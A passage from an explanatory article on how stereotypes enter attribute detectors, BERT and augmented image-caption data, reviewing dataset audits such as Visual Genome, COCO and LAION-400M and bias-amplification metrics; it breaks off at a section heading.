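# Stereotypes in Visual Attribute Detectors and Masked Language Models, and How They Enter Augmented Data

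## How detectors, masked language models and data augmentation work

Data augmentation makes new training or test examples for a machine-learning model by altering existing ones or generating them with another model. Attribute detectors and masked language models are often used to alter examples. An attribute detector finds objects in an image and attaches descriptive words to them, such as "wooden" or "young". A masked language model predicts hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. Both learn from labels and text that people wrote, including the stereotypes in them, and can reproduce those stereotypes in the augmented data.

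*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with short human-written captions. One human caption describes a girl sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. ShareGPT4V, an automatic method, produced a much longer caption for the same photograph, which mentions a cozy kitchen, a striped tablecloth and a man on a couch whose presence "suggests a family setting". Hirota and colleagues flag the long caption for mentioning a gender that the image does not contain, and for a sentence that may be gender-stereotypical. A model trained on the long caption is also trained on the mentions of the man and the family.

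### Stereotypes, mistakes and unequal error rates

A stereotypical association is a link that a model makes between a social group and a trait, role or object because the two often occur together in its data, not because the input shows it. A label based on such an association can still be correct. For example, a model may correctly label a woman in hospital scrubs "nurse", but the label rests on a stereotypical association if the model would have labelled a man in the same scrubs "doctor".

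A labelling error is evidence of a stereotype only when it is part of a pattern, with the wrong word applied to one group more often than another in comparable images. *Improving Closed and Open-Vocabulary Attribute Prediction* includes a photograph in which a model describes the sky and a boat correctly but wrongly labels a person "old" and "talking". One mistake like this is not evidence of a stereotype.

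Models can also work less well for some groups. A detector that misses more women than men has an unequal error rate even if it never associates either group with a trait. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used the object detector YOLO11 to find people in about 400 million captioned web images. They tested whether it worked less well for some demographic groups and found no systematic difference. Their gender classifier, a separate model, sometimes assigned a gender from the clothing when a person was mostly out of view, which is closer to a stereotypical association.

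Hirota and colleagues measure bias in captions in three ways that line up roughly with this division. Gender error is the share of captions that call a woman a man or the reverse. Recall disparity compares how reliably captions mention the objects that are in the picture. For each of $m$ kinds of object, it takes the share of its appearances that the captions mention, separately for images of men and of women, and averages the gaps:

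$$\text{disparity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\text{Recall}_{\text{man},j}-\text{Recall}_{\text{woman},j}\right|$$

The leakage score, or LIC, comes closest to measuring stereotypes. Computing it means hiding the gender words in captions, training one classifier to guess a person's gender from model-written captions and another from human captions, and comparing their accuracy. If gender is easier to guess from the model-written captions, they carry more gendered detail than the human ones. The measures match the three faults only roughly, because one fault can cause another. For example, a captioner that calls every snowboarder a man makes gender errors because it associates snowboarding with men.

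All these measures rely on perceived gender, which an observer or a classifier assigns from appearance and which may differ from the person's identity. Perceived race has the same limitation and is harder to label consistently. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images, the two agreed on race and ethnicity with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

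### How an attribute detector works

*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced the bottom-up attention model, the most important detector here, to supply image features to other systems. The model extends Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. A neural network first turns the image into a grid of features. A smaller network slides over this grid and proposes boxes that probably contain an object. The detector then pools the features inside each box and outputs a probability for every object class and a corrected outline. The average of the features in box $i$ is a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers.

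Anderson and colleagues added a further output for attributes. It joins $v_i$ to a learned vector $e_c$ that stands for the object's class $c$, and passes the result through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities summing to one. In symbols, the probability of attribute $a$ is

$$p(a \mid v_i, c) = \text{softmax}\big(W[v_i ; e_c] + b\big)_a$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and the options are 400 attributes plus "no attributes". So the name of the object is an input to the attribute prediction. During training, $c$ is the true class from the human annotation. In use there is no true class to consult, and the code of a PyTorch version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, fills the gap with whichever class the detector itself scored highest.

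Suppose two boxes have nearly identical features, but the detector labels one "man" and the other "woman". The attribute layer then receives a different $e_c$ for each box, and this alone can change its score for "young". This scenario is realistic because Anderson and colleagues deliberately left overlapping classes such as "person", "man" and "guy" unmerged among their 1,600 object classes. We cannot tell from the architecture how large the effect is for people, or whether it is noticeable. Removing $e_c$ would not fully solve the problem, since $v_i$ also contains visual cues to gender.

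Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, include the object's name in their attribute model so that it can learn that balls are round and suppress impossible pairs such as a talking table. The model multiplies each channel of the image features by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the name, which filters out features irrelevant to that object. But training cannot distinguish "tables do not talk" from "women are pretty", because both are regularities in the labels, and a model that exploits them will score better on more labels of the same sort.

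Anderson and colleagues took their labels from Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 images whose objects people described in free text. *Visual Genome* (2016) reports 1.8 million attributes, about 18 per image. Each image contains many objects, however, and Pham and colleagues count only 0.73 attribute labels per object and describe the labels as noisy. They also point out that the dataset has no negative labels. If nobody labeled a man "young", he may be old, or the annotator may not have thought his age worth mentioning. A detector trained on such labels therefore learns which attributes annotators choose to mention as well as what people look like.

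Anderson and colleagues added the attribute output to help the detector learn good features. Their captioning system used only those features and discarded the predicted attribute words. An augmentation program that copies those words into a caption therefore relies on an output that the detector's designers did not use directly.

### How BERT fills a blank

BERT is the standard example of a masked language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training procedure randomly selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage. It replaces 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT must then predict the original token at each selected position from the context on both sides.

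To make a prediction, the network computes a vector for the masked position that depends on the whole sentence. From this vector it derives a score $z_w$ for every entry $w$ in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(z_{w'})}$$

Training a masked language model raises the probability it assigns to the original token behind each mask. The model therefore learns to predict what writers tend to write, whether or not the context justifies that prediction about the particular person described.

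Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, the documentation page for one common version, shows the result for two sentences that differ in a single word. These are the five likeliest fillers for each:

| "The man worked as a ___." | "The woman worked as a ___." |
|---|---|
| lawyer, 4.8% | nurse, 16.9% |
| waiter, 3.7% | waitress, 15.0% |
| cop, 3.6% | maid, 5.6% |
| detective, 3.1% | housekeeper, 4.8% |
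| doctor, 2.7% | cook, 3.0% |

Waiting tables is the only job on both lists. The probability is also much more concentrated for women, with 45% in five words, compared with 18% for men. Grammar explains some of the difference, since "waitress" already means a woman, but it does not explain "nurse" or "lawyer". Two sentences are weak evidence on their own, and researchers have built bias scores that make such comparisons over many pairs.

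BERT has no access to the image that a caption describes. When a program inserts a blank before "driver" and uses BERT to fill it, BERT's only input is the rest of the caption.

### Kinds of augmentation

Augmentation usually serves a downstream task, meaning the later job, such as classification or captioning, for which someone trains a model on the data. The simplest model-based method is word substitution. Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, illustrates it with a sentence from a film review, "the actors are fantastic", which has the label "positive". A thesaurus offers "thespian" in place of "actors". A language model also offers "movies", "stories" and "songs", which are not synonyms but leave a natural and still positive sentence. Kobayashi draws the replacement at random from the model's probabilities, after adjusting them with a temperature $\tau$:

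$$p_\tau(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p(w \mid \text{context})^{1/\tau}$$

A high temperature flattens the distribution and brings in rarer words. A temperature near zero picks the likeliest word every time.

The method fails when it replaces "fantastic", because the model also gives high probability to "bad" and "terrible". Kobayashi's fix was to give the language model the label as an extra input, so that it favours words suited to a positive review. Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to BERT in *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*. Kobayashi's tests showed modest gains, with average accuracy over six tasks rising from 77.5% to 78.2% for one type of classifier. The fix also protects only the task's own label. In a sentiment dataset, "the nurse was kind" and "the doctor was kind" are equally positive, so the label does not stop the model from choosing "nurse" whenever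 the next sentence contains "she".

Word insertion works the same way, except that the program places blanks between existing words and the sentence grows. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared this older method with paraphrasing by the much larger models GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, in a study with 267,300 training runs. The resulting classifiers were about equally accurate in most settings, and the larger models had a clear advantage only when there were roughly 5 to 20 original examples per label. For one batch of data, insertion cost about 30 cents and paraphrasing about $5. Cegin and colleagues also checked a tenth of the new sentences by hand and judged 95% to 97% of the insertions and substitutions valid, meaning that they kept the sense and label of the original. A sentence with a stereotyped adjective could easily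 pass that check.

Group swapping, or counterfactual augmentation, adds copies of examples with only the social group changed. For example, it adds "the woman worked as a lawyer" to a dataset that contains "the man worked as a lawyer". In training data, the usual aim is to weaken an association, since "lawyer" now appears equally often with both words. Swapped pairs can also test a model, because its output should not change when only an irrelevant group word changes.

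Caption enrichment lengthens image captions, mostly for training. Hirota and colleagues describe three versions. ShareGPT4V uses GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to write a detailed description. FuseCap runs several vision models, including an object detector, and uses ChatGPT to merge their output with the original caption. CapsFusion uses ChatGPT to merge the original caption with a second one from BLIP, an automatic captioner.

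Developers can also generate texts or images from scratch, typically to enlarge a training set that is too small or has too few examples of some group. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that using synthetic data in an unsuitable setting can produce biased models. One reason is that users generally do not know which properties of the source data a generator has reproduced. A generated set might have the same proportion of women as the real one but misrepresent what the women are doing.

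Researchers also edit test data to check whether a model still performs well on the changed examples. *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning* (Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar, 2023) introduces XMAI, which combines a bottom-up attention detector with BERT to insert descriptive words into captions, and compares it with text-only edits such as replacing names. Stereotypes in training data can shape the model trained on it, but in test data they distort the measurement, because a model may score lower for failing to match an image with an inaccurate description.

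Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, now do much, but not all, of this work. In the 2025 pipeline of Girrbach and colleagues, YOLO11 found the people, multimodal models labelled a sample of them and wrote the captions, and smaller trained classifiers labelled the full collection.

### Where a stereotype can enter

A pipeline that combines these parts has four places where a stereotype can get in:

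- The source data. Visual Genome's annotators chose which people to call "young", and the authors of BERT's books and encyclopedia articles chose which jobs to give to women. Any skew here exists before a model is involved.
- The detector. It can get a person's gender wrong, or attach an attribute partly because of the name it has given the object. Later steps generally treat its output as a fact about the image.
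- The language model. BERT fills a blank with what is usual in text. Larger models can do much the same at greater length, and Hirota and colleagues suspect them as a source of the bias in enriched captions, made worse by the lack of human review.
- The selection step. Some rule has to choose among the candidate words, and the rule can make a skew larger than it was.

The selection step involves no learning, but it can make the output much more skewed than BERT's probabilities. In the example above, BERT rates "nurse" about 5.6 times as likely as "cook" for the woman. Sampling at a temperature of 1 preserves that ratio. A temperature of 0.5 squares it, to about 32, and a rule that always takes the top word writes "nurse" every time. Even if BERT's probabilities had matched its training text exactly, these last two rules would have made the output more skewed than the text, which researchers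 call bias amplification.

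## Audits of the image data that detectors learn from

Stereotypes can first enter through the source data, and the first audits of it examined photographs that paid workers had described. Flickr30K has more than 30,000 of these photographs, with five descriptions each. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) showed that the workers went beyond what they could see, although researchers had assumed otherwise. In one photograph, a blond girl and a bald man with crossed arms look at each other. One worker described only that, but two others called the man her boss, and another wrote that a manager was talking to an employee about job performance.

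Van Miltenburg also sorted the 697 images whose descriptions contain the word "baby". A keyword search found a mention of race for 5 of the 504 white babies, 3 of the 66 Asian babies and 4 of the 36 black babies. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that the workers treated white as the default. Comparing workers with one another would not necessarily expose this habit, because if most of them share a stereotype, their labels will agree and still be skewed.

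COCO has similar problems. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky paid workers to label the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO photographs. Lighter-skinned people were 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people, and men were twice as common as women. Only 226 of 15,762 images were of darker-skinned women. They estimated that the human-written captions mention race for 0.03% of people who appear white and 0.54% of people who appear Black.

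COCO's captioners also guessed at gender. *Fairness in AI Systems* (2023) shows photographs of surfers and other partly visible people whom every captioner called a man, although the picture does not show the person's gender. It does not count how often this happened, but Zhao and colleagues provide a rough upper limit. Earlier studies had inferred people's gender from the captions, and Zhao's workers could not settle on one gender for 32.3% of the images labelled this way. Some of those images contain both men and women, so the share of guesses must be lower.

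The images themselves also differ by gender. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to distinguish COCO images of women from images of men, and then hid more and more of each image. The classifiers' AUC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, was 93.4% on whole images and 70.8% with a rectangle covering the person. It was still 58.0% when the classifier received only the image's average red, green and blue values, probably because many of the men are on grassy sports fields while many of the women appear in close-up. Although these differences are not stereotypes in themselves, they mean that a model trained on COCO can learn to guess gender from the surroundings, and covering the people will not prevent that.

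### Visual Genome

The bottom-up attention detector learned its attribute words from Visual Genome, so an audit of those words for stereotypes would be the most useful one here, but there appears to be no published one. Researchers have studied the names that annotators gave to people and the questions they wrote about the images, but not whether annotators called women "pretty" or men "athletic" more often in comparable pictures.

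*Visual Genome*, the paper documenting the dataset, describes a cluster of attributes for people that includes "athletic", "young", "fit", "skateboarding", "skinny" and "male". This is very weak evidence that annotators associated being athletic with men, because a group of words counts as a cluster if each pair occurs together at least once. The cluster does not show how often annotators called women athletic.

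The best evidence on names comes from Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023), in *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*. They found that 67.2% of the objects Visual Genome's annotators had named "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" were male. They also used ManyNames, a dataset in which about 36 people each named the same object in a Visual Genome image, to compare names like "surfer" with names like "woman" for people playing sports. Sports names made up 46% of the names for men and boys and 35% of those for women and girls.

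Some of that gap may come from the photographs. Meister and colleagues found that the people in COCO whose poses their classifier labeled male tended to be in action, while those whose poses it labeled female tended to be standing still. Visual Genome draws its images from COCO, and it is easier to name someone as a surfer when they are riding a wave than when they are standing on the beach. Harrison and colleagues did not control for pose, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the people doing the naming.

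They also tested a naming model built on the image network that Anderson and colleagues had pretrained on Visual Genome, with further training on ManyNames. It gave sports names 48.5% of the weight for male athletes and 36.6% for female athletes, about the same gap as in the human names. They found no evidence of amplification, but they had only 89 test images. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the bottom-up detector's data and output together, though it concerns nouns rather than attributes.

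A skew in Visual Genome can also pass into data that a program generates from it. In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) counted 111,286 questions about men and 56,013 about women written by Visual Genome's annotators, a ratio of 2.0. The questions in GQA, a later dataset, were generated automatically by filling templates from lists of the objects and relationships in Visual Genome's images. The ratio in a sample of GQA was 1.7, so the templates did not remove the imbalance inherited from Visual Genome.

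### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M contains 400 million web images, thousands of times more than these datasets. Its captions are alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. Developers mainly use the dataset to pretrain general models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. An audit of LAION-400M is therefore less relevant to the bottom-up detector than to newer systems that learn from web data.

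Girrbach and colleagues could not label this many images by hand, so they built a chain of models:

- YOLO11 drew 276.8 million boxes around people (an appendix gives 267.4 million). The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size, and kept 199.9 million.
- Three multimodal models labelled the gender of the people in 3 million of the boxes. The options were female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of them ones on which all three models agreed.
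- They used these boxes to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the rest.

For race and ethnicity, they added a step by first searching the alt text for country names and ethnic terms, such as "India" for South Asian. They then kept an image only if all three models chose the category that the search term suggested, which happened for 33.5% of the candidate images for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino".

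The gender classifier matched the labels the three models had agreed on for 97% of its test images, and the race classifier did so for 87%. The gender classifier also matched 95% of the human labels in one other dataset and 90% in another. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score, 90%, to errors in the human labels.

They then took 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "suspect" and "fraud", and found every image whose alt text contained one. For each group $g$ they computed how far its share of these images differed from its usual share:

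$$\Delta_g = \frac{P(g \mid \text{crime word})}{P(g)} - 1$$

A value of +100% means that the group's share doubles.

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people labelled Middle Eastern is about three times as high in images with crime words as in the dataset as a whole. The alt text describes the whole image, so the person in the box might be a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than a criminal. Some of the words are also ambiguous, such as "battery", which presumably brings in many images of phones and cars. But CLIP learns from the pairing of image and text, whatever the writer meant, so even these captions can strengthen the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words.

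An automatic sentiment score also rated captions as negative more often for images of men (33%) than for images of women (21%). Captions for images of women scored higher on a hate-speech detector, although its makers had trained it partly to find hatred of women, and many of its high scores were for adult content.

### From the data to the models

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether models reproduce the gender skews in the data. They took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word $c$ they found the captions containing it whose images show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. They then measured how strongly CLIP associates the same word with each gender:

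$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

Here $F$ and $M$ are sets of images of women and men, and the cosine measures how close an image is to the word in CLIP's embedding space. A positive $d(c)$ means the word is closer to the images of women. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, the measure was the share of people who looked like women in the images produced by prompts such as "A picture of a sailor".

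A straight line fitted the results fairly well. For CLIP, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the images of men and women used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. These values are the basis for the headline result that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

That figure is easy to misread. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for:

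$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_c$ is the model's bias on word $c$, $\hat{y}_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average. Suppose a model took every skew in its data and doubled it. The points would still lie on a straight line, and $R^2$ would be 1. The same is true if the model shifted every word towards men by the same amount. So a high $R^2$ tells us that the words with the most skewed data are also the ones on which the model is most skewed. It does not tell us whether the model is more biased than its data.

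Models sometimes seem to be more skewed toward men than the data is. Words that occur about equally often with men and women tend to be associated more with men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion mostly draws men for many roles that are mostly female in the data.

The fit does not prove cause either. For CLIP, a causal link is very plausible, since the models Girrbach and colleagues tested learned from this dataset. But "nurse" may also lean female because it appears alongside other words that do, and counting nurses in the data cannot separate the two explanations. Changing the counts and retraining CLIP could, but they did not do this. The case is weaker for Stable Diffusion, which learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection whose contents they assumed are similar.

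The other 30–40% includes measurement error and indirect links between words, so it can't all be attributed to bias that the models added. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

The result also held only partly when the researchers repeated the CLIP test on 59 crime words. Nearly all the words leaned male in both the data and the model, but the size of a word's skew in the data was a poor predictor of its size in the model. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words. For race, the test was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

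### Auditing data with model-made labels

Using models to audit data for stereotypes is partly circular, because the models may have learned the same stereotypes. For example, if a gender classifier labeled everyone in an apron a woman, an audit based on its labels would find that aprons go with women, even if half the people in aprons were men.

The gender classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained sometimes relied on clothing. Meister and colleagues go further and argue that such classifiers may be predicting something like who is most likely to be holding an umbrella, rather than gender in any meaningful sense. Requiring three models to agree removes their individual mistakes, but not a stereotype that all three share. Van Miltenburg saw the same problem with human workers.

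Even so, the gender results are probably sound. In the human check of 648 images, the classifier never labelled a man as a woman or a woman as a man. It erred by picking a gender where people chose "unclear" or "mixed". The CLIP result also holds, with a somewhat lower $R^2$, on test images from other sources, including Phase, a set of web images with human gender labels that came with *Uncurated Image Text Datasets* (2023). The Stable Diffusion result is a little less certain because InternVL3-2B, one of the three models used to label the dataset, also labelled the generated images. Any systematic error in its labels could make the data and the output look more alike than they are.

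The race results are less certain. The classifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654), but neither figure is high, and White and Middle Eastern were among the categories that people found hard to tell apart. Mislabelling matters most for small groups. For example, if 3% of the labelled people were Middle Eastern and 60% were White, wrongly labelling an extra 5% of the White people in crime-related images as Middle Eastern would be enough to double the Middle Eastern share of those images.

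Such an error is possible because of how the researchers built the classifier. It learned "Middle Eastern" from images whose alt text named countries such as Iraq and Syria. If many of these were news photographs of war, it could have learned to treat soldiers or rubble as a sign of ethnicity, and alt text for news photographs probably also contains words like "terrorist" and "suspect". There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the human check cannot rule it out, because the researchers balanced those 648 images by predicted gender and race, not by what the captions said. Asking people to label a few hundred of the images whose captions contain crime words would show how much of the 206% is real.

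## Controlled tests of image classifiers and detectors

The LAION-400M audit showed that models tend to be skewed in the same direction as their data, but its main statistic could not show whether they exaggerate the skew. To find out, researchers run a trained model on new images similar to its training images, and compare the labels it gives with the labels it learned from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced this test for gender in images. (A different Zhao led the 2021 audit of COCO captions.)

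The study used two datasets, imSitu and COCO. imSitu labels each photograph with an activity, such as cooking, and with the people and things involved, including the "agent" who carries out the activity. The study kept 212 activities that people do, with about 60,000 images. For COCO, it used 66 kinds of object and took the person's gender from the captions. In both cases the model scored the gender and the activity or objects jointly, so each could influence the other.

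### The bias score and mean amplification

For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$, the bias score is the share of $o$'s appearances that involve $g$:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} c(o,g')}$$

Here $c(o,g)$ counts how often $o$ and $g$ occur together, and $G$ is the set of genders, which in this study contains only "man" and "woman". In the imSitu training images, women filled 66% of the agent roles for cooking, so $b(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) = 0.66$. In the model's predictions the figure was 0.84, so the model amplified the skew by 0.18. The paper's abstract describes the same result as a rise from 33% to 68%, but those figures are the gaps between women's share and men's share.

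Mean amplification averages this difference over all the activities or objects:

$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g} \; \sum_{o \,:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \big( \tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g) \big)$$

where $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde{b}$ is the score in the predictions and $|O|$ is the number of activities or objects. With two genders, $1/|G|$ is one half, so each activity counts once, for whichever gender has the majority in training.

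Mean amplification was 0.050 (five percentage points) on imSitu and 0.036 on COCO, though a table in the same paper gives COCO values of 0.032 on the development images and 0.040 on the test images. Amplification varied widely across the imSitu activities. Only 46% of them showed any, but some of those changed a great deal. For example, women were 60% of the people serving in the training images and 88% in the predictions, while men's share of the people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%.

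### Why choosing the likeliest label exaggerates a skew

Always taking BERT's top word makes its output more skewed than its probabilities, and always choosing an image model's likeliest label can have the same effect. Suppose that 53% of cooking images give no usable clue to the cook's gender, perhaps because only the hands are visible, and that the model labels the other 47% correctly. Since 66% of the cooks in training were women, "woman" is the best guess for every unclear image. The share of women in the predictions is then

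$$0.53 \times 1 + 0.47 \times 0.66 \approx 0.84$$

which matches the observed result, although the 53% is only an illustration. If the model instead labelled the unclear images at random, choosing "woman" 66% of the time, the overall share would stay at 66%. But it would be wrong on about 45% of the unclear images, compared with 34% when it always chooses "woman". Developers who want the most accurate labels will therefore usually choose the likeliest one.

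Zhao and colleagues found more amplification where the training data was more skewed. Mean amplification was 0.072 for imSitu activities and 0.081 for COCO objects with a majority above 70%. The simple version above implies the opposite, that amplification should be largest for activities with only a slight majority, since they have the most room to grow. The finding makes sense if most images contain weak clues rather than no clues. When the training data is almost evenly split, a weak clue is enough to decide the label, and mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel. When 80% of the training examples are women, the same weak clue that the cook is a man does not outweigh the majority, so the label is still "woman".

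The best evidence for this explanation comes from Wang and Russakovsky's (2021) reanalysis of the COCO predictions in *Directional Bias Amplification*. The model labelled 75.6% of the images "man" when the true share was 71.2%. Without retraining it, they moved the cut-off between "man" and "woman" until the overall shares matched, and mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. So nearly all of the measured amplification came from the rule that turned scores into labels. The model may still have treated some objects unfairly, because increases for some objects can cancel decreases for others in the average.

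The original remedy was more complicated and less effective. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the scores for the whole test set to keep the gender ratio for each activity or object within 0.05 of its training value. This cut amplification on COCO to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy. The method needs all the images at once, which is a problem for a captioning service that handles one photograph at a time but not for a program that augments a complete dataset.

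### What amplification leaves out

A model that copied the 66% for cooking exactly would have an amplification of zero. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that the measure counts different rates for men and women as a problem only if they differ from the rates in the training data. It is a good test of whether a model makes a skew worse, but a low score is weak evidence that the model's labels are free of stereotypes.

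Measuring bias amplification also requires a correct answer to compare against, and some tasks have none. Wang and Russakovsky illustrated this with FitBERT, a tool that uses BERT to fill in blanks, on sentences that pair a pronoun with an occupation. They measured how far BERT's pronoun probabilities for each occupation departed from several possible baselines. For the same model output, the amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against rough counts from Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment statistics.

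The Wikipedia figure comes closest to a comparison with BERT's training text, and at 0.037 ± 0.031 it is barely above zero. This test used BERT's probabilities directly instead of picking the top word, so the value should be small if the likeliest-label explanation is right. However, the counting method was crude, linking "she" to the doctor in "She went to see the doctor", and BERT's training text also included books.

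### Separating the two directions

The 2017 score has another weakness. If a model's output contains too many men with keyboards, it may be calling women at keyboards men, or it may be reporting keyboards that are not there when it detects a man. Wang and Russakovsky therefore split the measure in two. In their notation $A$ is the social group and $T$ is the task label, here an object. $T \to A$ amplification means that the object changes the gender label, and $A \to T$ amplification means that gender changes the object label. Both use the same formula:

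$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\to} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{a,t} \big[ y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at} \big]$$

$$\Delta_{at} = \begin{cases} P(\hat{T}_t{=}1 \mid A_a{=}1) - P(T_t{=}1 \mid A_a{=}1) & \text{for } A \to T \\ P(\hat{A}_a{=}1 \mid T_t{=}1) - P(A_a{=}1 \mid T_t{=}1) & \text{for } T \to A \end{cases}$$

A hat marks a prediction. The indicator $y_{at}$ is 1 if group $a$ and object $t$ occur together more often in training than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. In images that contained a keyboard, the model labelled 78% of the people as men, when the true share was 70%. In images of men, however, it predicted keyboards too rarely (0.20% of the time, against a true 0.32%), so the fault was in the gender label.

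The indicator also corrects an error in the 2017 score, which classed ovens as a male object because men were in 56% of the COCO images with ovens. Men were in about 71% of all the images, so ovens appeared with men less often than chance would suggest. When the model reduced men's share with ovens by ten percentage points, the change counted as a reduction in bias under the 2017 score, although the model had strengthened the link between ovens and women.

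Wang and Russakovsky then trained new models on COCO with the people visible, covered by a noisy mask, or covered completely. They averaged five runs of each:

| Measure | People visible | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 score | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Object changes gender label | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Gender changes object label | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Covering a person removes the evidence that should determine the gender label, so the models relied on the objects instead. For keyboards, the amplification in the gender label rose from about 2 percentage points to 31. Amplification in the opposite direction, from gender to object labels, was close to zero even with the people visible, so gender had little average effect on which common objects these models reported. This is mildly reassuring about object names, but less informative about attributes such as "young"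 or "pretty", where the evidence in the image is weaker and the label is partly a matter of opinion.

They did test "young" on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which that label is more often applied to women. Changing the ratio of young women and older men to older women and young men in the training data had a clear effect on amplification. Differences between three network architectures were not clearly larger than the variation between runs of the same network. That variation was large even when the runs were about equally accurate, so small differences between single models, including those in the 2017 paper, are weak evidence.

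*DPA* (2024), a more recent metric, measures the same two directions but estimates each from how well a separate model can predict one label from the other. The leakage score for captions is based on a similar idea.

### Gender words drawn from the scene

Captioning models have the same problem. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) tested a captioner on COCO images in which men outnumbered women by about three to one. The captioner described 34% of the women as men, but only 4% of the men as women. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 81% of the model's used male words, compared with 40% of those written by people, who often chose a neutral word.

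Some of these errors could come from images for which COCO's human captioners had guessed the gender. In a workshop version of the study, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) used only images for which at least four of the five human captions gave a gender. The captioning model still got 62.8% of the women right, compared with 86.2% of the men. The agreement between human captioners makes guessing a less likely explanation for most of the gap, although they could have made the same guess.

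To find which parts of an image led the captioner to a gender word, Burns and colleagues covered one square at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct gender word fell. The square with the largest effect was on the person in 43% of images, twice the rate for a randomly chosen point, and elsewhere in the rest. When it was on an object, the object was more often an umbrella or a suitcase for "woman" and a truck or a pizza for "man". The captioner could therefore get someone's gender right by relying on an object instead of the person, which an error rate would not show.

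Showing the captioner as many women as men during training barely changed its overall error, which went from 12.8% to 12.9%. Burns and colleagues suggest that women and men were still unbalanced for particular objects, since equal totals do not ensure equal numbers with each object, such as snowboards.

A model called the Equalizer was more successful. It adds two terms to the training objective. The first applies when the person is covered and penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". The second penalises uncertainty between the two words when the person is visible. The share of women called men fell from 34% to 13%, partly because the Equalizer used neutral words such as "person" more often. However, the scene still had some influence. With the person covered, the Equalizer produced about twice as many captions about men as about women.

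The Equalizer could also make the rest of the caption more stereotyped. In one example from Wang and Russakovsky, the original captioner described a photograph as a man riding a motorcycle with a dog on the back. The Equalizer correctly changed "man" to "woman", but placed her on a bench next to the dog. In another caption it added a bikini. These few selected examples don't measure how often this happens, but they show why a program that corrects gender words also has to check the other words. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" would remove the errors in the gender word but leave the invented bikini in the caption.

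### Searching for attributes that nobody thought to test

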